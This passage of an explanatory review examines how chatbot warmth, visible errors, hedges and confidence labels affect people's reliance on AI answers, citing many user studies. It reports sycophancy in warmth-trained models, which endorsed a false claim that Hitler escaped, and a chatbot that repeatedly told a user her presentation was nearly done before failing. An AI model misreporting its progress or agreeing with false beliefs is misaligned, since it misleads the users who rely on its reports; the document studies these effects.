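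Participants trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical, incapable of subjective judgement and unable to detect emotions. Part of this belief concerns warmth, but the part about judgement concerns ability, so a friendly manner may make a chatbot seem more able as well as kinder, even though it is not evidence of ability.

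Some participants could also click a button to check the answer, others had to click it before continuing, and a third group saw only a small icon warning of possible errors. Trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those with a choice clicked, though they may have been more doubtful to begin with.

Because the chatbot gave everyone false information, any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment therefore can't show whether the conversational style would also have made people trust true answers more. The results of Yazan and colleagues suggest that it would. If so, the friendly chatbot made people more accepting of its answers, true or false, without making them worse at telling the two apart. Liao and Sundar measured trust and credibility, but not whether anyone acted on the advice.

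### Training for warmth adds errors

In the chatbot experiments so far, researchers decided which answers would be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues instead tested whether making a model warmer causes it to give more wrong answers. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

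The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the task. After the training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points. News reports are likely to repeat the abstract's range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above these averages.

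In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a user asked whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. An original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together", then said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support this.

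The gap between the warm and original models depended on what else the user wrote:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The rise in errors when users express false beliefs is a sign of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong.

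Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The error rates of these versions ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals, so retraining alone does not explain the warm models' extra errors. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the average gap in error rates only slightly, to 6.99 points. Most of them did about as well as before on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, so a developer who relied on such tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, produced similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

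The cause is uncertain. People may often soften the truth to be kind in the conversations that models learn from, or the people who rate replies during training may reward warmth over correctness. All five models date from 2024, and companies with more elaborate training might avoid the problem.

This experiment measured how often the models made errors. Nobody had to decide whether to follow the warm models' answers, so we can't tell whether users would have noticed the extra mistakes. But the results do mean that we can't treat a chatbot's friendliness as only a matter of style, because the same training that makes people more inclined to agree with it may also make it wrong more often.

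### Whether warmth can make reliance appropriate

If an AI's tone is equally friendly whether its answer is right or wrong, the tone can't help users tell the two apart, and can at most make them accept more answers of both kinds.

Some users reject too much good advice, and a friendlier system would help them accept more of it. In the first section's example, where the AI was right 80% of the time and the user alone 50%, accepting 60% of the answers gave a score of 68. If a warm manner raised acceptance to 70%, the score would rise to 71, although the user would also accept 14 wrong answers instead of 12. Warmth would therefore benefit this user overall, even if they became no better at judging answers.

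That benefit is easy to lose if warmth makes the chatbot less accurate. If its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, the average drop in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the user who accepts 70% of the answers would score about 66, lower than before the chatbot became friendly. To get back to 68, the user would have to accept about 80% of the answers, including 22 wrong ones.

Warmth may be a sign that a reply is less reliable. The warm models in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues did especially badly when users were sad or held false beliefs, which is when a comforting reply is most tempting. If the most comforting replies are also the least reliable, users should be more careful with them, but participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues tended to agree more with the warm chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues compared whole models, though, so it is still unclear whether the warmest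 replies from a single model are the most likely to be wrong.

An expressive manner may indirectly help people rely on a machine appropriately. In the Pepper experiment, participants' trust in the robot predicted what they did next only when it was expressive, not when it was motionless. If expressiveness leads people to act on their opinion of a machine, their reliance might respond more closely to the errors they see. But the robot lost influence in both versions, so any such effect has not yet been shown to improve decisions. Rapport might also make people more receptive when a system corrects itself.

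A designer could also make tone informative by having a chatbot sound cheerful only when it has good grounds for its answer. Users would then have a reason to pay attention to its tone. But the cheerfulness would signal confidence, and it would help only as far as that confidence was calibrated, meaning it matched how often the answers were right.

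## What users do after seeing an AI make a mistake

Errors that users notice are better evidence of how reliable an AI system is than a friendly tone, because a system that has failed often will probably fail again. A sensible user would rely on such a system less and, ideally, learn which of its answers to doubt. Most experiments have tested whether errors lower overall reliance, but few have tested whether users get better at choosing which answers to accept.

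### How human advisers lose a reputation

Psychologists studied this question with human advisers before chatbots existed. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports three studies of how much weight people give to advice and a fourth of how much they will pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They formed a view of an adviser quickly and revised it unevenly, which led Yaniv and Kleinberger to suggest that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

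Losing more trust after a wrong answer than one gains after a right answer can be rational. Imagine an adviser on two-choice questions who is either an expert, right 95% of the time, or a guesser, right half the time. A right answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is the expert by only 1.9 (0.95 ÷ 0.5), because guessers are often right too. A wrong answer divides those odds by 10 (0.5 ÷ 0.05), so it takes four right answers to make up for a wrong one.

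Mistakes only damage a reputation if people notice them. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's work, participants guessed the dates of historical events and could adapt to an adviser's quality even without seeing the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, say that some guesses may have been wrong enough to reveal how little the adviser knew, as a date of 1450 for the US constitution would be.

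### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

People may judge machines more harshly than they judge each other. A driver who picks a slow route to work will usually think little of it, but may stop using a GPS that makes the same mistake. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) uses this example to introduce five studies of what people do after seeing an algorithm err.

In one study, 361 people played a business school admissions officer and were asked to forecast how well real students had done, using information such as test scores and interview quality. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, a second made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, a third saw both sets of results, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would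 depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. The other studies, with between 206 and 1,036 participants, varied this design, and in one the rival forecaster was another participant.

The model outperformed the human forecasters in every study. But participants who had seen it make forecasts were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and his co-authors concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

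Here the aversion was underreliance, since participants who rejected the model could expect a smaller bonus. But they had to choose one forecaster for all ten students before seeing any forecasts, so they couldn't reject only the model's bad ones. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants had learned from the model's errors when to doubt it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same three researchers, reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

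*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference, with people following advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Logg and her co-authors also pointed out that the 2015 paper covers a different situation, in which people have seen an algorithm err, although other researchers have cited it as if it were about how often people use algorithms in general. People may start with a high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see mistakes.

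Jones and colleagues found something similar with a language model. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser by text message. The researchers controlled how often the adviser was right by telling it which answer to argue for. In one experiment, the adviser was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant, and participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. When the adviser disagreed with them on the first question, before they had seen whether its advice was right, participants adopted the model's answer 83% of the time and the person's answer 50%.

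An adviser, either a language model or a human, got all or half of four questions right and then disagreed with the participant on a fifth. Participants adopted the model's answer 90% of the time if it had been right on all four questions, and 55% of the time if it had been right on half. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant. Mistakes therefore reduced reliance on the model more than on human advisers, as algorithm aversion would predict. But unlike in the forecasting studies, they did not make people prefer the human adviser. Participants followed a model that had been right half the time about as often as a human who had always been right.

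The gap may have other causes. Human advisers often explained even their correct answers badly, so participants may have given them little credit for being right. Participants also had to guess whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Almost everyone with the language model guessed correctly, but about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI.

### Bidding for a tool that sometimes fails

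A bid measures reliance more finely than a choice between two forecasters. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, asked 577 American adults to bid for the use of an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants earned 10 cents for each result they predicted correctly, which gave them a reason to pay attention.

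They then saw new diagrams and, for each one, bid for a chance to have the tool draw it, which would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded. The computer picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price (not the bid) and wrote an instruction for the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth, because a lower bid may lose them a bargain and a higher one may make them pay too much. They did not see the results of their own instructions until the end, so they could judge the tool only by the ten demonstrations.

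Participants who saw more errors bid less, and both drops were significant. The last two columns below are calculations that Anthis and colleagues did not make. The first shows what the chance would be worth if the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had just seen. The second shows the success rate at which the average bid would equal the chance's value.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value at the observed success rate | Success rate that would justify the bid |
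|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 42% |

Between the best and worst records, the tool's value fell by 20 cents but the average bid fell by only 6, so participants responded to the errors they saw much less than they should have. If the observed rates are a fair guide, those who saw five errors bid almost the right amount, while those who saw only one bid 18 cents too little.

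The calculation has limits. Participants wrote their own instructions, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's. Risk aversion also lowers bids, because a bidder can pay and get nothing back. Finally, ten attempts are a small sample, a good reason not to take a rate of 90% or 50% at face value.

Doubts about writing instructions do not fully explain the bids, though. If participants had expected to write a good enough instruction 60% of the time, the three chances would have been worth 27, 21 and 15 cents. The top value matches the highest average bid, but the 12-cent fall is twice as large as the fall in actual bids. The experiment did not include some things that might change the response, such as the tool stating high confidence before a failure or apologising after it.

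Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to do more harm than errors on hard ones, because they thought such errors would make the tool seem unpredictable. AI systems often fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern researchers call the "jagged frontier". Average bids were $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference. Errors on easy diagrams did more to lower participants' general expectations of how useful AI would be to them. They also lowered bids among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, at least in the group that saw five errors. That last result came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated.

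Perhaps people don't mind an odd pattern of failure if they can see it. The demonstrations ran from easy to hard or from hard to easy, which made the pattern easy to spot. Participants who noticed it could have bid high for the kinds of diagram the tool could draw and low for the others. Such bidding would be the clearest sign that the errors had made reliance more appropriate, but Anthis and colleagues tested hypotheses about average bids, so their tests do not settle whether anyone did this.

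### When the error comes

Thirteen good answers and one bad one give a user the same evidence about a system in any order, unless the system is getting better or worse. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order still matters to people. The 364 participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media, and each watched an AI classify 14 images. Everyone outside a control group saw the AI raise one false alarm. It was either serious or minor, and it came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

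Trust was lowest, at 2.72 on a five-point scale, when a serious false alarm came at the end, compared with 3.35 when that false alarm was minor. In the written comments, some people said they got over an early mistake once the classifier did well. One moderator said it went from a "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". Another participant complained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

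The evidence on timing is weaker than it looks. The significant differences between particular groups were all in the military setting, and each was between the serious late error and either a minor error or no error. Freel and colleagues report no significant difference between a serious error at the end and one at the beginning, the comparison that would isolate timing. When they excluded participants who saw no errors, the overall effect of timing was only just significant (p = .047). Earlier studies of robots also conflict on whether early or late failures do more harm.

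Participants rated their trust but never had to act on a classification. If timing does affect reliance, a developer could increase reliance without improving the product by ending a demonstration on a success, a risk that Freel and colleagues raise.

### Asking users to look for faults

One way to make errors more visible is to ask users to look for them. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 Americans to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair responses. Participants held 551 conversations with it and could flag anything they found. Afterwards they considered the chatbot more trustworthy than before, whether or not they had found a problem.

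The University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction* reports that many users failed to find the faults they expected in a chatbot. They treated the session as an audit, which the chatbot passed if nothing went wrong. They tended to look for obvious faults, such as political favouritism or help with illegal acts, but a chatbot can avoid these and still show subtler bias. The chatbot's professional tone, quick replies and citations also helped to reassure them.

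It is reasonable to think better of a system after it passes a test, but how much better should depend on how hard the test was. Most people don't know how to write a hard test for a language model. Ratings also rose among people who did find problems, which is more surprising. These people may have expected worse, or the helpful replies may have outweighed the bad ones. Tolsdorf and colleagues measured perceived trustworthiness, so we don't know whether they would have followed more of the chatbot's advice, good or bad.

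### Errors that users do not see

In the experiments on forecasts, diagrams and images, participants knew when the AI had failed. People who ask a chatbot something usually don't know the answer and may never find out that the chatbot was wrong. Jones and colleagues measured how much this matters by telling some participants the correct answer after each conversation and leaving others to judge for themselves. In their experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model. After four conversations, it argued against the participant's answer to a final question. The table gives the share of participants who adopted its answer.

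| Final question | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Assistant right all four times | Right twice | Wrong all four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Participant confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

When participants did not see the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong every time was about as persuasive as one that had been right every time. (The gap between 38% and 48% is not significant.) Jones and colleagues had expected participants to pick up on indirect signs, such as weak arguments, as people apparently had with the historical dates. To some extent they did. In the earlier rounds, participants who did not see the correct answers were much harder to persuade of wrong answers than of right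 ones, and some of them rated the unreliable assistant as having made more errors. But they did not then rely on it less, perhaps because they felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to dismiss the assistant.

Even a confirmed error did not always reduce reliance much. Unsure participants who had just learned that the assistant was wrong four times in a row still switched to its next answer 61% of the time, compared with about 40% expected by chance, even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Similarly, people in the robot experiments thought less of a faulty robot but still did what it asked. However, the participants using the assistant received no payment for accuracy and had little idea of the answer, so following it may have seemed as good as guessing.

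An AI answer that people can't check may also stop them from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. The researchers chose such questions so that sensible use of a good tool couldn't explain any drop in "I don't know" answers.

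With no money at stake, participants without AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while those with AI declined between 1% and 6%. Participants with AI also got fewer questions right, with an average accuracy of 9.2%, compared with 27.5% without AI, so some must have given up right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without. "I don't know" answers also nearly disappeared in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically.

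In three of the experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. People became a little more careful. In the fourth of the five experiments, participants with AI asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions with these payments and 5.27 without them, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16% with the payments. They still declined only 8% of the questions, compared with 41% among people without AI under the same payments. At those rates, a participant with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and one without AI about 3 cents.

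The experiments deliberately used an AI that was much worse than the people using it. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that we don't know whether people would say "I don't know" so rarely with an AI that is usually right, or how much that would matter, since most of the extra answers would then be correct. The experiments also never showed participants that the AI had been wrong, so we don't know whether seeing one mistake would have made them more cautious.

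### Carrying on after a failure

Outside experiments, people often keep using an AI after seeing it fail at something important. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), a team that included Google researchers, collected diaries and interviews from 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025. One participant, a business owner they call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the presentation herself. She was angry, but said "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore". The failure counted for little beside the help she credited the chatbot with giving her, which included helping her to leave a religious cult.

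Sal, a medical student, asked a chatbot for investing advice and found out only after a long exchange that it had made up a key figure. He later laughed about it and said the mistake had not made him more cautious, because the chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable."

Beacock and colleagues argue that these people kept using AI because it made them feel more capable, and that this feeling often outweighed concerns about accuracy. That seems plausible for this group, but the researchers recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so the study would not have included anyone who had given up on AI after a bad mistake.

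Continued use also doesn't imply overreliance, since Rhonda could reasonably keep a tool that helps her in many ways and stop trusting it with deadlines. Sal's attitude is more worrying. He expected the system to be unreliable, so he should have checked its figures before relying on them, but he noticed the mistake late, and his low expectations seem to have made it easier to dismiss. If many users think as he does, a visible error will change very little, because it only confirms what they already say they believe.

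### When a seen error improves reliance

Relying less on a system across the board helps only if the user would do better without it. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, having seen earlier errors helped participants who were confident and right when the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Only 21% gave in to an assistant that had been wrong every time, compared with 67% for one that had been right. Participants who abandoned the statistical model for their own forecasts were also reacting to real errors, but the model's forecasts were better than theirs, so switching cost them money.

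Users gain more when errors follow a pattern they can learn. Suppose the diagram tool always fails on complex diagrams and always succeeds on simple ones, and a participant faces five of each, with prices spread evenly between nothing and 50 cents. A participant who has learned only that the tool works half the time does best by bidding 25 cents on every diagram, for an expected profit of about 63 cents. A participant who has learned the pattern from the same five errors can bid the full 50 cents for simple diagrams and nothing for complex ones, and expects to make $1.25, twice as much.

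There is little evidence yet that people learn such patterns from a language model's mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation and adjusted how often they followed the assistant. Yet they were no more accurate on the final question after discussing it (47%) than before (51%). The researchers had expected people with an unreliable assistant to examine each claim more carefully and so favour the true ones. Judging by changes in confidence, participants whose assistant had always been wrong were worse at favouring true claims than those whose assistant had always been right.

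People's own knowledge did help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Combining their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that participants who were 50% sure of their first answer were about as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. Among those who were 90% sure, true answers had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. This is little help to people who ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

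## Hedging and expressed confidence

People who can't check an answer can still notice how sure it sounds. A hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" could therefore make users cautious before they act, whereas they learn from an error only afterwards. Confident wording could make a wrong answer harder to doubt.

### The confidence heuristic

The "confidence heuristic" is the habit of taking confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, had people compare two imaginary financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's forecasts were more extreme than the results justified, and the other's were better calibrated. People tended to prefer the overconfident adviser and to think that adviser knew more.

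Trusting confident advisers more makes sense as long as they are surer of what they know than of what they are guessing. It fails with an adviser who always sounds sure, but listeners may reconsider once they learn that the adviser was sure of something false. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses in a mock trial. People believed a confident witness more at first. But after learning that each witness had got a detail wrong, they found the one who had been unsure of that detail more credible than the one who had been certain.

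Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap Talk and Credibility*, found that people who learned how accurate advisers had been gave low credibility ratings to those who were confident but inaccurate. When this information was missing or cost money, confident advisers had more influence whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in paying to see a confident adviser's record, which could have shown whether the confidence was justified.

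Chatbot users often get no feedback on whether an answer was correct. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who never saw the correct answers relied on an assistant that was always wrong about as much as on one that was always right. If the confidence heuristic applies to chatbots too, those that sound confident will influence users more, and users will rarely have reason to start trusting them less.

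### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of hedges from a language model in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. In a preregistered experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. The engine answered without hedges, with first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but...") or with impersonal ones ("It's not clear, but..."). First-person hedges made participants less confident in the system, less likely to agree with it and more accurate in their own answers. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy rose because participants followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, although they still followed some.

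Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not significant. The effects of the two kinds of hedge may not differ significantly, so this doesn't prove that the word "I" makes the difference. Microsoft, where several of the researchers worked, now recommends first-person hedges in its guidance for designers. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells designers to test them with real users.

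Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after various opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
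| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Reliance differed by 28 percentage points between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain", though few English speakers would see much difference between the two phrases. A system that picks between such phrases for variety could arbitrarily change what people do.

A hedge can easily lower reliance without improving it. In the first section's 100-question example, the user scored lower when hedges were placed at random than when they were placed mostly on wrong answers. Hedges improve reliance only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and if users notice and understand them. The accuracy gain in the experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests that hedges can meet all these conditions, at least when study participants have been asked to judge answers.

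### What the model computes and what users hear

Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence in an answer from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, but users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the model's confidence with users' confidence in its answers. They showed 301 people questions and the explanations that three models from OpenAI and Google gave for their answers, then asked how likely each answer was to be right. Most participants lacked the expertise to judge the answers from their own knowledge.

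The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy and how closely users' confidence does. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model and its users separate right answers from wrong ones. Users overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, including when the answers were no better.

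A second experiment used explanations of three lengths, which opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Both gaps narrowed when the wording matched the model's own confidence. The narrower discrimination gap is the more encouraging result, because lowering everyone's confidence by the same amount would not have narrowed that gap.

The size of the overestimate may be misleading, though, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover high and low model confidence about evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would have guessed too high even if they had read the explanations perfectly. In the multiple-choice part of the study, participants also answered the questions themselves with the model's help, but the researchers calculated both gaps from people's estimates of whether the model was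 right, so narrower gaps don't by themselves show better decisions.

### Confident answers in five languages

The same expression of doubt can mean different things in different languages. Japanese speakers, for example, soften statements more often than English speakers do. To test how this affects hedging, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models answer exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with an expression of certainty or doubt in each answer.

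Strong wording was a poor guide to accuracy. In English, GPT-4o got 19% of all questions wrong and 11% of those it answered with strong wording, so its strong wording was somewhat informative. For the two Llama models, strong wording was almost uninformative. The larger model got 33% of all questions wrong and 36% of those it answered with strong wording, while the figures for the smaller model were 41% and 38%.

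The researchers then gave bilingual participants hard geography questions in English and in French, German or Japanese. Participants saw only the start of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer themselves. They relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time. People tend to rely even more on replies that express neither certainty nor doubt, so they seem to assume the AI is confident whenever it doesn't hedge.

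GPT-4o used weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers. Participants who used both languages relied on hedged replies more in Japanese than in English. They may have been right to, because a phrase that a system uses in most of its answers doesn't help users identify the doubtful ones.

Rathi and colleagues estimate the risk of overreliance by multiplying how often confidently worded answers are wrong by how often people rely on confident wording. For GPT-4o, the estimate is 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. It assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, which the experiment could not test because participants never saw the answers. It also combines error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, so it is only a rough guide.

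### How people read a confidence label

Designers can also show confidence in a label beside the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Each answer was either correct or wrong, and the wrong labetalol dose started at 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots had a label of high or low confidence, a confidence figure of 85% or 30%, or a sentence about how much sources agreed. Others had only source icons, or nothing added.

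Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on a five-point scale and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a significant but tiny difference. Even low-confidence answers scored above the midpoint, although some were labeled 30%, which should mean the answer is probably wrong. Perhaps people skimmed the labels, or perhaps fluent, detailed answers influenced them more than the labels did.

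The researchers assigned the confidence labels without regard to whether the answers were right, so the labels could not have helped anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A high-confidence label raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as ratings of right ones. The study therefore shows how strongly people react to a label, but not how well they would use one that tracked accuracy.

Once participants learned whether the answer was correct, the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference to their trust. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 after high confidence and by 0.41 after low confidence. Warren and colleagues compare this with algorithm aversion and suggest that chatbots should err towards low confidence. But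 trust may have fallen further after high confidence only because it started higher. The mock jurors ended up believing the overconfident witness less than the unsure one, but this study did not find as clear an effect.

At the time of the study, four of the six researchers worked at Meta, which makes its own chatbot. The study measured ratings of one screenshot, and participants did not have to decide whether to follow the advice.

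Interviews with eight users, aged 16 to 29, suggest why labels may have so little effect. Some took "85% confident" to mean an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it matched the source. One assumed high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between meanings during the interview. Most preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, but in the experiment they received the lowest trust ratings of all the indicators.

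In a survey of 1,000 American users by the same team, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways respondents checked answers.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) examined how confident errors affect people over time, using a betting game in which people repeatedly saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence. A few confident errors reduced trust and made people do worse in the game, and recovery was slow. Correct answers given with low confidence also did damage, though of a different kind. If people keep rejecting advice after the system's stated confidence has become accurate again, they are relying on it too little.

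### A hedge in the wrong place

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used recordings of a puzzle game to test how much it matters if a system hedges the wrong answers. In each recording, a person described a puzzle piece to an AI, which had to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person could not see which piece the AI chose. The 210 participants read these exchanges and decided whether to accept the AI's choice, undo it, ask the AI to explain or check, or give a clearer instruction. The AI had chosen correctly about 36% of the time.

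Each participant saw one of five versions, with 41 to 43 people in each group:

| What participants saw | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, with hedges only on wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| The description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
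| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Participants who saw the original message could not tell right choices from wrong ones at all. A plain description of the piece helped a good deal because people could compare it with the instruction, and it did not make the AI sound any less confident. Hedges placed on about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones helped further, but the researchers could place them this way only because they knew the correct answers. Participants who saw these hedges did about as well as those who could see the board.

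A real system has to base its hedges on its own uncertainty. For the fourth version, the researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the one the person wanted, and added a hedge whenever the probability was spread too widely across the pieces. Of the 42 hedges this produced, 29 were on wrong choices, a precision of 69%. Hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well, because about 64% of all the choices were wrong.

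When the model hedged a right choice, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, but this figure comes from only 13 choices, and Poelitz and colleagues report it descriptively, without testing it. Acceptance of hedged wrong choices fell from 57% to 41% (p = .22), and acceptance of right choices overall fell by 18 points (p = .09). Neither fall was significant, nor was any other difference in acceptance between this version and the plain description. The firm result is that the model's own hedges worked much worse than perfectly targeted ones.

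The researchers conclude that badly targeted hedges "can do more harm than good". Taken at face value, their averages support this. Compared with the plain description, the model's own hedges would prevent about 4 wrong acceptances in every 100 choices but lose about 7 right ones. Perfect hedges would prevent 13 and lose 2. But these averages are very uncertain, and losing a right acceptance may do little harm if the person only asks the AI to check. Participants were also judging recordings, so they never experienced the delays or mistakes their choices could cause.

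### Calibration is not enough

The model in the puzzle game was fairly well calibrated across the full set of recordings, which shows that calibration alone doesn't make hedges useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a system is right 75% of the time and labels every answer "75% confident". It is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from the label which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that research has concentrated on calibration and neglected systems' ability to distinguish their correct answers from their errors.

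Researchers often measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The 2026 paper finds that most published results for factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In the puzzle game, the model's AUROC was 0.65 across all the recordings but only 0.5 on those that participants saw.

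The paper gives an example of the limits of a score like 0.80. To cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, a model would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, 75 of them right, it would give fewer than 38 right answers and about 2 wrong ones. If the model hedged the doubtful answers instead, most of its right answers would carry a hedge, and users who rejected every hedged answer would lose just as many right answers.

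Even a modest confidence signal is useful only if it reaches the wording. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, asked whether models at least use hedges consistently by their own standards. They had each model answer a question, then answer it again several times, and counted how many of the new answers contradicted a given sentence in the first:

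confidence in a sentence = 1 − (contradicting answers / new answers)

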